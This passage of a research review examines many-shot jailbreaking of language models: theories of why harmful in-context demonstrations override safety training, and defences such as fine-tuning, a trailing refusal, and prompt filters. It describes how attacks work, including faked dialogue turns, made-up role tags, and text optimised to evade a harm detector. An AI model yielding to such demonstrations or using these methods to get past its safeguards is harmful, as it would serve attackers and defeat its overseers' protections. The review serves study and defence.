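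The theory is also consistent with the finding that varied demonstrations work better than similar ones. Once the model has read the earlier examples, one that closely resembles them is easy to predict in either mode, so it adds little new evidence. Zhang and colleagues represent this by subtracting a penalty for each pair of overlapping demonstrations. They chose the penalty to produce this effect, so the effect does not independently confirm the theory.

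### Tests of the Bayesian account

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded its hidden states under different sets of demonstrations and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. This evidence for two modes is weaker than it looks, because the states came from the model's responses. Refusals and compliant answers are very different texts, so their states could form two clusters even if the model doesn't first infer a mode and then act on it.

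They also fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their measured success rates and used it to predict the rest. The inputs were the number of harmful demonstrations, their share, the number of harm categories and the strength of the perturbations. The predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, so the curve is useful for forecasting, although many other smooth, rising curves might have done about as well.

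Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did compare rival curves. Their law predicts the probability of the next example after *n* examples of the same task:

P(next | n) = [ ρ₊·P₊^(qn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(qn+1) ] / [ ρ₊·P₊^(qn) + ρ₋·P₋^(qn) ]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, and P₊ is the probability that a model certain of that task would give each example. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities under the alternatives, and *q* measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. With no examples, the result is the average of P₊ and P₋ weighted by the priors, and it approaches P₊ as *n* grows. For simplicity, the law treats all the examples as identical, as does the power law.

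This law is attractive because its parameters can be interpreted. If safety training only makes a behaviour less expected, ρ₊ should fall while P₊ stays the same, and demonstrations should be able to bring the behaviour back. If training removes the behaviour itself, P₊ should fall too.

Arora and colleagues first tested this on small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on artificial text, which was generated by five random processes with different statistics. They then trained the models further to favour one process and suppress the other four, and gave them demonstrations of the suppressed ones. Small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning on the favoured process changed the priors strongly but left what the models had learned about each process largely intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppression held. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred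 and rejected outputs, changed more of what the models had learned. It lowered the probabilities even for the favoured process, and after enough of it none of the laws fitted well.

The Bayesian law extrapolated best in these artificial tests. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5% of a learning curve, the average relative error on the rest was 4.9% for the Bayesian law and 6.2% for the power law. When they fitted all the data, the differences nearly disappeared.

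Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve with no Bayesian motivation, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore claim that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but not that they have proved language models are Bayesian learners.

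Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version had lower priors for harmful behaviour, but in both versions, enough demonstrations raised the probability that the prompt called for such behaviour to nearly 1. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes the prior. This agrees with the finding that safety training raises the power law's intercept but doesn't change its exponent. However, their conclusion depends on treating the parameters of their own law as meaningful, and that law fits real models no better than its competitors.

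### Where the formula and the power law disagree

The simple log-odds formula and the measured power law give curves of different shapes. The table continues the invented example with a prior of 0.001. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful mode, so a lower score means the model is closer to a jailbreak. The last column shows a power law that matches the formula's scores at 1 and 10 demonstrations.

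| Demonstrations | Score with equal evidence from each | Score under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 1.45 |
| 30 | 0.0003 | 1.19 |

If each example provides equal evidence, the score falls linearly at first, then exponentially once the harmful mode becomes the more likely one. Under a power law, the score keeps falling, but ever more slowly. The two curves can look alike over a short range of prompts but differ enormously beyond it.

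In practice, later demonstrations do seem to have less effect than earlier ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with text, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 10.8% with no demonstrations, 29.2% with 4, 35.7% with 8 and 46.9% with 12. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode, as their fitted curve does, the first four demonstrations added an average of about 0.31 each to the log-odds, and the next eight added an average of less than 0.1 each.

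Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reconcile the two forms by letting evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. They also include activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards some behaviour. Their formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−δ)

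where *b* is the prior log-odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, *a* and γ are constants, and δ sets how quickly the examples lose force. If δ is zero, every example counts equally. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

n* = [ −(a·m + b)/γ ]^(1/(1−δ))

A low prior helps the defender more when the evidence is discounted. With δ at 0.5, doubling the size of *b* quadruples n*. In the invented example, lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million would then raise the number of demonstrations the attack needs from 14 to about 55, compared with 28 without discounting.

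Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 demonstrations of five personas that its training suppresses, including psychopathy and narcissism. The model answered yes or no to statements that someone with each persona would accept or reject. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and its predictions of n* correlated at 0.97 with the actual crossing points. Two other models of similar size and a task with permuted sentiment labels gave similar results.

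Behaviour can change suddenly near n*, which is worrying for safety testing because a developer who stops testing slightly below that number could find almost no sign of a problem. Predicting n* from shorter prompts would help, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, and all of their personas reduced to a choice between two answers. Their steering method also had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, one of the models they tried.

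Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match earlier measurements. It does not follow from Bayes' rule, under which an ideal learner would count each independent example in full. One possible reason for the discount is that examples overlap. Anil and colleagues offer another, using a simplified model of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. They describe two ways such heads would produce power laws, but did not test whether either operates in a real model.

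### Demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

The optimisation account starts from changes inside the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful query and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They plotted these states on a two-dimensional map fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, which occupy different regions. With one demonstration, the query lay in the harmful region, where the model normally refuses. It moved progressively closer to the harmless region with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and lay inside it with 16. Both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed this drift.

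In a related experiment, Anil and colleagues replaced the usual speaker labels in the invented dialogue with unfamiliar ones. They report that the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels as the demonstrations went on.

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Let Z(x; θ) be the internal representation of query *x* in a model with weights θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the training loss on the i-th harmful example. One training step of size η on *N* examples changes the weights to θ − (η/N)Σgᵢ. If the step is small, a first-order approximation, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives

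Z( x; θ − (η/N)·Σᵢ gᵢ ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N)·Σᵢ ∇Z(x; θ)·gᵢ

The right-hand side is the query's original representation plus a small change from each example. The formula therefore shows how a little fine-tuning would move that representation. The movement is a sum of contributions, as the drift also appears to be.

The derivation does not show that reading the demonstrations causes this movement. The left-hand side of the equation already describes a model whose weights have taken a training step, so the derivation assumes the similarity it is meant to establish. Chen and colleagues call the two states "structurally isomorphic", but their main experiments do not test this directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and checking whether its representations move in the same direction.

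The approximation also holds only for small steps, whereas the drift is large enough to move a query from one region of the map to the other. The formula divides by *N*, so it averages the gradients. If the demonstrations are similar, the average gradient for 16 is about as large as the gradient for one, so the formula would explain a growing drift only if the step size η grew with the number of demonstrations.

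Chen and colleagues use an earlier mathematical result to support the comparison with fine-tuning. That result expresses the effect of the context on one part of a transformer as a small change to that part's weights. In their version, the change depends on the query as well as the demonstrations. Fine-tuning produces one new set of weights that is used for all queries, so the two processes would differ even if the result were exact.

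The drift is also compatible with the Bayesian account, because a rising probability that the prompt calls for compliance must be represented somewhere in the model. The comparison with fine-tuning may be most useful for finding defences, since it suggests that a demonstration of refusal would shift the model back towards refusal.

### One bad example among many

In ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line, the effect of a bad example can be worked out exactly. The method chooses a slope β that fits the examples while a penalty λ pulls it towards zero:

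minimise over β: Σᵢ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + λβ²

With one input per example, the solution is

β = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / ( Σᵢ xᵢ² + λ )

The two accounts agree in this case, because a Bayesian learner whose prior makes slopes near zero the most probable would estimate the same solution that gradient descent on the penalised error reaches.

With four identical examples that each have input 1 and label 1, and a penalty of 1, the estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. If an attacker changes one label to −9, the sum of the labels falls from 4 to −6 and the estimate changes sign, to −1.2. With sixteen examples, the clean estimate is 16/17, or 0.94. The same change lowers it to 6/17, or 0.35, which is much less accurate but still has the right sign.

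More examples therefore help when the attacker controls a fixed number of them, but not when the attacker controls a fixed share. Changing four of the sixteen labels to −9 gives −24/17, or about −1.41, which is slightly worse than changing one label out of four.

The attacker in advICL edits every demonstration, each within its own limit. In the ridge model, the closest equivalent is to lower every label by some amount *c*, which moves the estimate by

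n·c / (n + 1)

The attacker's influence is half of *c* with one example and 0.89 of *c* with eight. Extra examples increase it slightly because each one is already altered, and together they outweigh the ridge penalty. The ridge model is only an analogy for advICL, which changes words but not labels.

### Attacks on transformers trained for regression

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained transformers to solve regression tasks from examples in the prompt. Each task had a hidden linear rule with 20 inputs, and the prompt usually contained 40 examples of it. The attacker altered some of the examples to make the model output a number of the attacker's choice.

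Altering one example is provably enough to force any output from a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Such a model performs one step of gradient descent on the examples, and its prediction is a weighted sum of their labels. An attacker who knows the weights can solve for the label that produces the desired prediction. An attacker who cannot change the label can change the example's input instead. A longer prompt reduces the influence of each example, but the attacker can compensate with a more extreme value because the model cannot discard outliers.

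Full transformers with the GPT-2 design were also vulnerable, though less completely. Changing the inputs of a single example brought an eight-layer model's output close to the attacker's target, while changing only the labels usually required altering several examples. Longer prompts improved robustness when the number of altered examples was fixed but barely helped when the proportion was fixed, as in the ridge model. Training on attacked prompts also helped, and models trained against three altered examples were considerably more robust against seven.

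These experiments provide some of the best evidence against equating in-context learning with a textbook algorithm. If a GPT-2-style model carried out one step of gradient descent, an attack computed for gradient descent should steer it to the same target. Such attacks made the model's predictions worse but missed the target. Attacks designed for ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty, also transferred poorly. Between transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, attacks transferred well if the models were small but poorly if they were large. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models trained in the same way may learn different procedures for the same task, which would complicate any theory that assigns one algorithm to all of them.

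### A bound that improves with capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask how far the tasks a model meets can move away from the expected ones before its predictions become unacceptable. They measure the shift, ρ, by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution of tasks has to move to become another. For linear transformers that perform ridge regression, they derive the bound

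worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + smaller terms

where *d* is the number of inputs, *N* the number of examples in the prompt and *m* the width of each attention head, which serves as the measure of capacity. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, *m* or *N*. For a given tolerance, the permissible shift grows with the square root of *m*, so four times the width allows twice the shift. More examples lower the ordinary error and the term with ρ², but they leave the term with √(d/m) unchanged, so they cannot fully make up for a lack of capacity.

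Zhang, Zhang and Liu assume the central factor √(d/m) in their proof. They show that a ridge predictor has limited sensitivity to the task, but that result does not contain the width *m*. The dependence on *m* comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales in models with several attention heads. They checked the key derivations in the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises but not that the premises describe a real model.

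Simulations with widths from 4 to 1,024 gave an exponent of 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. The researchers also tested 21 language models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, measuring the largest share of demonstrations whose labels could be flipped while accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, that share was 44% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 51% for the 1.5-billion version and 59% for the 3-billion version. With four demonstrations, it was slightly lower for the 7-billion model (57%) than for the 3-billion one (60%).

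Flipped labels are not the kind of shift the bound describes, and Zhang, Zhang and Liu present this test only as qualitative evidence. Some of the figures exceed 50%, the largest share they say they tested, so those figures seem to be extrapolations. A model that stays accurate when most of the labels are wrong must be relying on what it learned in training, so its accuracy does not show that it learns well from demonstrations.

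### Are larger models more robust?

The claim that larger models are safer and Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer harmful demonstrations appear to conflict, but the two studies measure different things. In many-shot jailbreaking, all the demonstrations show the same kind of behavior, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them. The label-flipping test mixes correct and incorrect demonstrations, and the model does well if it finds the right rule despite the incorrect ones.

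A model that learns faster from demonstrations can do better on one test and worse on the other. Suppose a model starts with no preference between a rule and its opposite, and each demonstration adds *w* to the log-odds of the rule it supports. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the correct rule after 16 demonstrations.

| | Slow learner (*w* = 0.1) | Fast learner (*w* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
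| 12 correct, 4 reversed | 69% | 92% |
| All 16 reversed | 17% | 1% |

Models that learn quickly from examples in the prompt are less affected by a few bad ones, but an attacker who writes all the examples can redirect them more completely. Larger models showed this second effect when every label in the prompt was flipped.

In Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak results, larger Qwen3-VL models complied less often than the smallest one, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Converting the success rates for text into log-odds separates each model's starting compliance rate from the effect of the demonstrations.

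| Qwen3-VL model | No demonstrations | 12 demonstrations | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 37% | 72% | 1.46 |
| 4 billion | 30% | 63% | 1.40 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 62% | 1.77 |
| 30 billion | 21% | 60% | 1.75 |

The two larger models started out safer but moved further, so the order could reverse with many more demonstrations. However, the difference in movement is modest, and these figures illustrate how the findings can be consistent but don't prove that they are.

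Researchers also disagree about how a model's depth affects its response to examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, studied prompts that mislead a model with true statements. When a prompt repeats that a famous tennis player is not good at basketball, GPT-2 eventually names basketball as his best sport. In one example, this took 2 repetitions for the 12-layer version, 8 for the 24-layer version and 11 for the 36-layer version. Li and colleagues explain the trend with a linear transformer in which each layer performs one step of gradient descent. A deeper model can take smaller, better-chosen steps, so misleading examples pull it less far from what it learned in training.

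Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. Their attacker could optimise the altered examples freely, while the examples in Li and colleagues' theory must be correct and are copies of a single borderline case. Depth may therefore protect a model against repeated examples but do little against optimised ones. The GPT-2 versions also differ in width and total size, so depth may not explain the whole trend in the language tests.

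### Arguments that no model can be fully protected

The Bayesian formula suggests that if the harmful mode has any probability at all and each demonstration adds a minimum amount of evidence for it, a long enough prompt will bring it out. Wolf and colleagues (2023) formalised this reasoning in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove that, within their framework, some prompt can trigger any behaviour that a model retains with non-zero probability, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Training that weakens a behaviour without eliminating it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such prompts, and a protective instruction at the start of the prompt only increases how much text an attacker needs.

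The theorem assumes that the model's output is a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, and that the attacker can keep adding text that distinguishes between them. Evidence that accumulates more and more slowly, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, would not prevent the attack, because n^(1−δ) grows without limit when δ is below 1. Evidence with a finite total could prevent it, if that total were smaller than the prior log-odds against the harmful mode. Measurements on prompts of a few hundred demonstrations are not enough to reliably distinguish a very slow rise from one that stops. The required prompt might also be longer than the context window.

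Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) show in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function if given the right prefix, which is material placed before the input. A single attention head is enough. A prefix can therefore in principle supply a whole new behaviour, whereas the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem bring out one that the model already has.

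The proof constructs the "suitable weights" for the purpose, and training a chat model need not produce anything similar. The prefix consists of vectors that can take any numerical value, while someone using a commercial service can enter only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Greater precision also requires a longer prefix. The result rules out a general guarantee based on the transformer design alone, but it does not show that an attacker could make a particular chat model do whatever the attacker wants. Both theorems concern only the model itself, so they do not rule out outside protections such as a limit on prompt length or a filter that checks the answer before the user receives it.

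## Defences against harmful examples in the prompt

A developer can defend a model against harmful demonstrations by training it differently, adding text to the prompt, or screening prompts before they reach the model. Any of these defences can make the model refuse harmless requests or weaken the in-context learning that makes demonstrations useful.

### Training on the attack itself

An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer many-shot attacks safely. Anil and colleagues tried this with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the first, they fine-tuned a model on harmless answers to attacks with up to 10 demonstrations, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. For the second, they took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts in its training with attacks of up to 10 demonstrations. A second model scored the answers and penalised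 harmful ones.

Both versions raised the intercept of the power law, the attack's starting difficulty, but had little effect on the exponent. Devoting up to half of the reinforcement learning prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference, and the floor of the curve did not move significantly.

Harmful demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely after supervised training, and this is the effect that matters for safety. Harmless demonstrations had made harmless answers more likely before training, but after enough of it they had no further effect, presumably because the model already gave harmless answers without them.

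Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. But an attacker can undo some of the increase by combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak that lowers the intercept. They therefore doubt that a defence can last unless it lowers the exponent or raises the floor.

### Can training change the exponent?

Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to many-shot attacks. (Panickssery also worked on the earlier study.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. The attacks contained 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests or 8 to 65 insults. Half of them used the model's real role tags, the special tokens that mark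 user and assistant turns. The other half placed the whole invented dialogue inside the user's message, with made-up tags that varied between examples.

The table shows the share of replies that were appropriate, averaged over two judging models. The prompts contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of requests. Only the first set of requests and the insults came from the same sources as the training data.

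| Test set | Original model, real tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Original model, made-up tags | Fine-tuned, made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 98% | 99% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 96% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 98.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% |

Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the curve, which reflects the exponent. With real tags, adding demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the four test sets. On the first set, the likelihood still rose, but more slowly than before.

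Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and the earlier study's to the made-up tags in their training data. They report that without examples containing these tags, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Varied tags may force a model to recognise the attack by the dialogue's content, since the format keeps changing.

The two studies also differ in the lengths they tested. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more demonstrations than their longest training examples contained. Their result shows that a model can learn to resist attacks no longer than those it was trained on, but not that it would resist much longer ones. Length is probably not the only reason the results differ, because Anil and colleagues found the exponent largely unchanged over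 a range that included the lengths they had trained on. The models also came from different companies and had different safety training.

Ackerman and Panickssery projected that, on the first set of harmful requests, jailbreaks would begin to get past their defence at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the context window of their model, Llama 3.1, to be 8,192 tokens. Meta gives it a window of 128,000 tokens, however, and Chen and colleagues have since run the same model on prompts with 256 demonstrations. The projected failure point is therefore well within the context window, and testing the fine-tuned model there would be a simple way to find out whether the flatter slope holds.

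### Side effects of training

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether their model had become too cautious. It refused 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests significantly less often than the original model did, and it refused 200 harmful requests at least as often.

One test of ordinary in-context learning gave the model up to 64 examples in which a string of ones and zeros became a string of "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This result is encouraging, but it was the only test of its kind, and the number puzzles in the training data may have helped. The test does not show whether the model would still learn from demonstrations in tasks closer to the attacks, such as labelling toxic comments.

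The clearest drawback of fine-tuning was in style. Two judging models compared replies in long harmless conversations and chose the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model's replies had less explanation and fewer lists. When the judges saw replies one at a time, they rated the two models' replies equally appropriate. The model scored 7.85 on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, before fine-tuning and 7.73 after, a difference that was not significant.

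Other training methods have had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested MUSE, which fine-tunes a model on attacks spread over several turns, on the same Llama model. It reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 25.0%, but raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 9% to 28% on one benchmark and from 8% to 17% on another. The mix of training examples may explain part of the difference, since Ackerman and Panickssery deliberately included ordinary conversations.

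They also tried training the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies, hoping this would help it better distinguish real turns from fake ones. This flattened the slope very well, but they abandoned it because the model might also have been learning the harmful behaviour.

### Refusals and warnings at the start of the prompt

Developers who cannot retrain a model can put demonstrations of refusal before the incoming prompt. Wei and colleagues proposed this method, called In-Context Defense, alongside their few-shot attack. When Anil and colleagues tested it on Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful demonstrations and requests about deception, the attack success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. The Bayesian account would predict a small effect, because a few refusals are weak evidence against 205 examples of compliance.

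A written warning worked much better. Anil and colleagues placed text before and after the prompt to caution the model against being jailbroken, and the attack's success rate fell to 2%. They did not measure how the warning affected responses to harmless requests. Without such a test, particularly on requests that legitimately include many demonstrations, the result is hard to interpret, because a model that refused everything would also score close to zero. Some of the warnings that He and colleagues added to their in-context classifiers lowered accuracy on ordinary texts.

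Instructions at the start of a prompt can also become less effective as the prompt grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared a safety instruction in the system message with interventions that act directly on the model's hidden states. The tests used four known jailbreaks, each in a single message padded with extra text. On short prompts, the instruction worked about as well as the best interventions. As the padding grew, the instruction became less effective, and eventually the model did worse with it than without it. Interventions applied at every token kept working.

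These were not many-shot attacks. In the one attempt to use a similar method against many-shot attacks, Ackerman and Panickssery added vectors to the hidden states of a Llama model to help it tell the user's text from its own. The attempt failed because the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disrupted ordinary in-context learning.

### One refusal after the query

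Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, a defence that adds one demonstration of refusal to the end of the prompt, after the query. The demonstration is a question about getting around a computer's security checks, followed by a short refusal. It is the same for every model and attack, and a developer can add it without access to the model's weights.

The table shows the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench, as judged by LlamaGuard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. In this comparison, In-Context Defense used ten demonstrations of refusal.

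| Model | No defence | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues say these results are for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 demonstrations and 39.5% as Qwen's with 256. Qwen's rate with 32 was 22.0%. So the undefended figures for these two models seem to be their highest rates at any number of demonstrations. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but this does not affect the main finding, because the rates with SafeEnd stayed at about 4% or lower from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

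The position of the refusal mattered far more than the number of refusals. On Llama, the same refusal demonstration left the success rate at 58.0% when it came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle of the harmful demonstrations and 4.2% at the end. This is consistent with GPT-3's bias towards the last labels in its prompt and with the weak results for In-Context Defense. It may also help explain why Anil and colleagues' warning, part of which came after the prompt, worked so well.

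Chen and colleagues instead say that the added refusal works by reversing the drift that harmful demonstrations cause in the query's internal representation. This cannot be literally true of models such as Llama and Qwen, which process text from left to right. The hidden states at the query depend only on the text up to that point, so a refusal added after the query cannot change them. It can change only the later states from which the model produces its answer. The defence may still work, but the experiment does not confirm the theory of implicit fine-tuning that inspired it.

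SafeEnd's measured side effects were small. Across seven benchmarks of reasoning, conversation and long documents, no score fell by more than 0.7 points on any of the four models. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% in one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% in another. Qwen's rate doubled in the second test, from 1.6% to 3.2%. With 64 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's response time.

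These checks matter because SafeEnd ends the model's input with a refusal rather than the user's question. A low attack success rate could therefore mean only that the model can no longer identify the question it should answer, but its nearly unchanged benchmark scores suggest otherwise.

A bigger uncertainty is how SafeEnd would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Chen and colleagues tested it against four kinds of attack. Two of these adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and their success rate fell to zero. But none of the four was designed to defeat SafeEnd, and its demonstration never changes, which makes it easy for an attacker to study. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers.

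### Adding safe demonstrations only when they are needed

Demonstrations of safe behaviour can weaken an attack, but they can also reduce a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by adding eight demonstrations to every prompt in a set of standard benchmarks for models that read images and text. The average score of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and its score on visual mathematics problems fell from 79.0 to 75.6. The 2-billion-parameter version's average fell from 59.2 to 56.1. With five demonstrations, the larger model averaged 77.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra material overloads the context and makes the model too inclined to refuse. Most prompts are harmless, so the demonstrations would reduce performance for most users without benefiting them.

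Their solution is to add the demonstrations only when a prompt looks risky. A small separate model, the detector, gives each prompt a score *u* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to cause harm. Two thresholds then determine what happens:

- if *u* is below the lower threshold, the prompt goes through unchanged;
- if *u* is between the thresholds, the system adds five safe demonstrations just before the query;
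- if *u* is above the upper threshold, the system can refuse without consulting the main model.

The system learns the thresholds from examples by minimising

loss = error on harmless prompts + μ × failure to refuse harmful prompts

where μ sets how much safety counts relative to usefulness. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.7. Raising μ to 1.0 lowered the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B by a further 2.3 points, but it also lowered the average benchmark score from 71.5 to 70.1.

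The table compares the defences on that model, using attacks with eight harmful text demonstrations.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| In-Context Defense | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Safe demonstrations in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Safe demonstrations when risky | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The selective version recovers most of the lost usefulness. Its lower attack success rate is harder to explain, because adding demonstrations to fewer prompts should not by itself stop more attacks. Direct refusals account for some of the difference, but with refusals switched off the rate was still only 30.1%, compared with 36.5% when demonstrations were added to every prompt. The two methods may have used different demonstrations, since the version that always added them paired its safe answers with adversarially altered images. Selection may therefore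 contribute less to safety than the comparison suggests.

A success rate of 24.4% is also much higher than SafeEnd's, but the two studies used different models, judges and attacks, so these figures do not show which defence is better. Zhang and colleagues strengthened their harmful demonstrations with adversarial perturbations, while Chen and colleagues did not report doing so.

The detector is the defence's weak point. When attackers also optimised their text to lower its detection score, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 24.4% to 45.2%, close to the 53.1% seen with no defence. A more robust detector reduced this only to 39.2%. The defence was also less effective when the harmful demonstrations covered many topics, as a fixed set of safe examples may not counter all of them. Using the defence increased response times by 9–18%.

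### Removing role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete role tags from users' messages so that nobody can use them to fake earlier turns of a conversation. Attackers then have to mark the turns in some other way, such as with made-up tags. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, with tag deletion as the only defence, the original Llama model's replies were appropriate 99% to 100% of the time for all three sets of harmful requests, but only 36.5% of the time for insults.

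Anil and colleagues found no such protection in Claude 2.0. Swapping the tags, translating them or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" seemed to make the attack more effective. They suggest the model's safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats. Ackerman and Panickssery think their model may have been too weak to follow a dialogue with unfamiliar tags. If so, the protection would shrink as models get better at working out the structure of a text.

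Deleting tags from prompts has little effect on ordinary users, who rarely need to type them. But it does not stop harmful examples from developers whose programming interface lets them write the assistant's turns. The host also has to do the deleting, so this defence cannot protect a model that people download and run themselves. Fine-tuning can protect such a model until someone fine-tunes it again to remove the protection.

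### Filters in front of the model

The simplest filter is a limit on prompt length. It would stop the longest attacks, but Anil and colleagues consider it undesirable because it also makes the model less useful. A perplexity filter helps little, since harmful demonstrations are usually fluent text. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama, one such filter lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks only from 63.5% to 56.5%.

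Filters that examine the prompt's content are more promising, because hundreds of harmful answers give them plenty to detect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers of this kind. These are separate AI systems that look for misuse, including attempted jailbreaks, and stop the main model from responding when they detect it.

It is difficult to catch attacks without blocking too many ordinary prompts. At its default setting, Zhang and colleagues' detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. If, hypothetically, one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 24 of every 25 flagged prompts would be harmless. A more cautious setting missed no harmful inputs in the test but flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. False alarms matter less if the system responds by adding a few demonstrations than if it refuses, which is a good argument for having an intermediate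 response.

### Current models

Companies now rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to the capabilities of each of the three GPT-5.6 models. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) class many-shot prompting as a static attack, meaning one that relies on a prepared template, and note that many static attacks no longer work on the most advanced models.

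An attack can fail because the model refuses or because a filter blocks the prompt before the model reads it. A block protects the public as well as a refusal does, but it doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused or complied as readily as Claude 2.0 did. To find out, researchers would have to run the same prompts with the filter off and measure the intercept and exponent, which usually requires the company's cooperation.

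A block also does not show what the filter detected. It might have reacted to the prompt's length, the repeated dialogue format or the harmful content, and an attacker could try to avoid each in a different way. Shorter attacks still get through to some recent models. Zhang and colleagues' attacks with 12 text demonstrations succeeded about half the time on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash through the companies' ordinary APIs.

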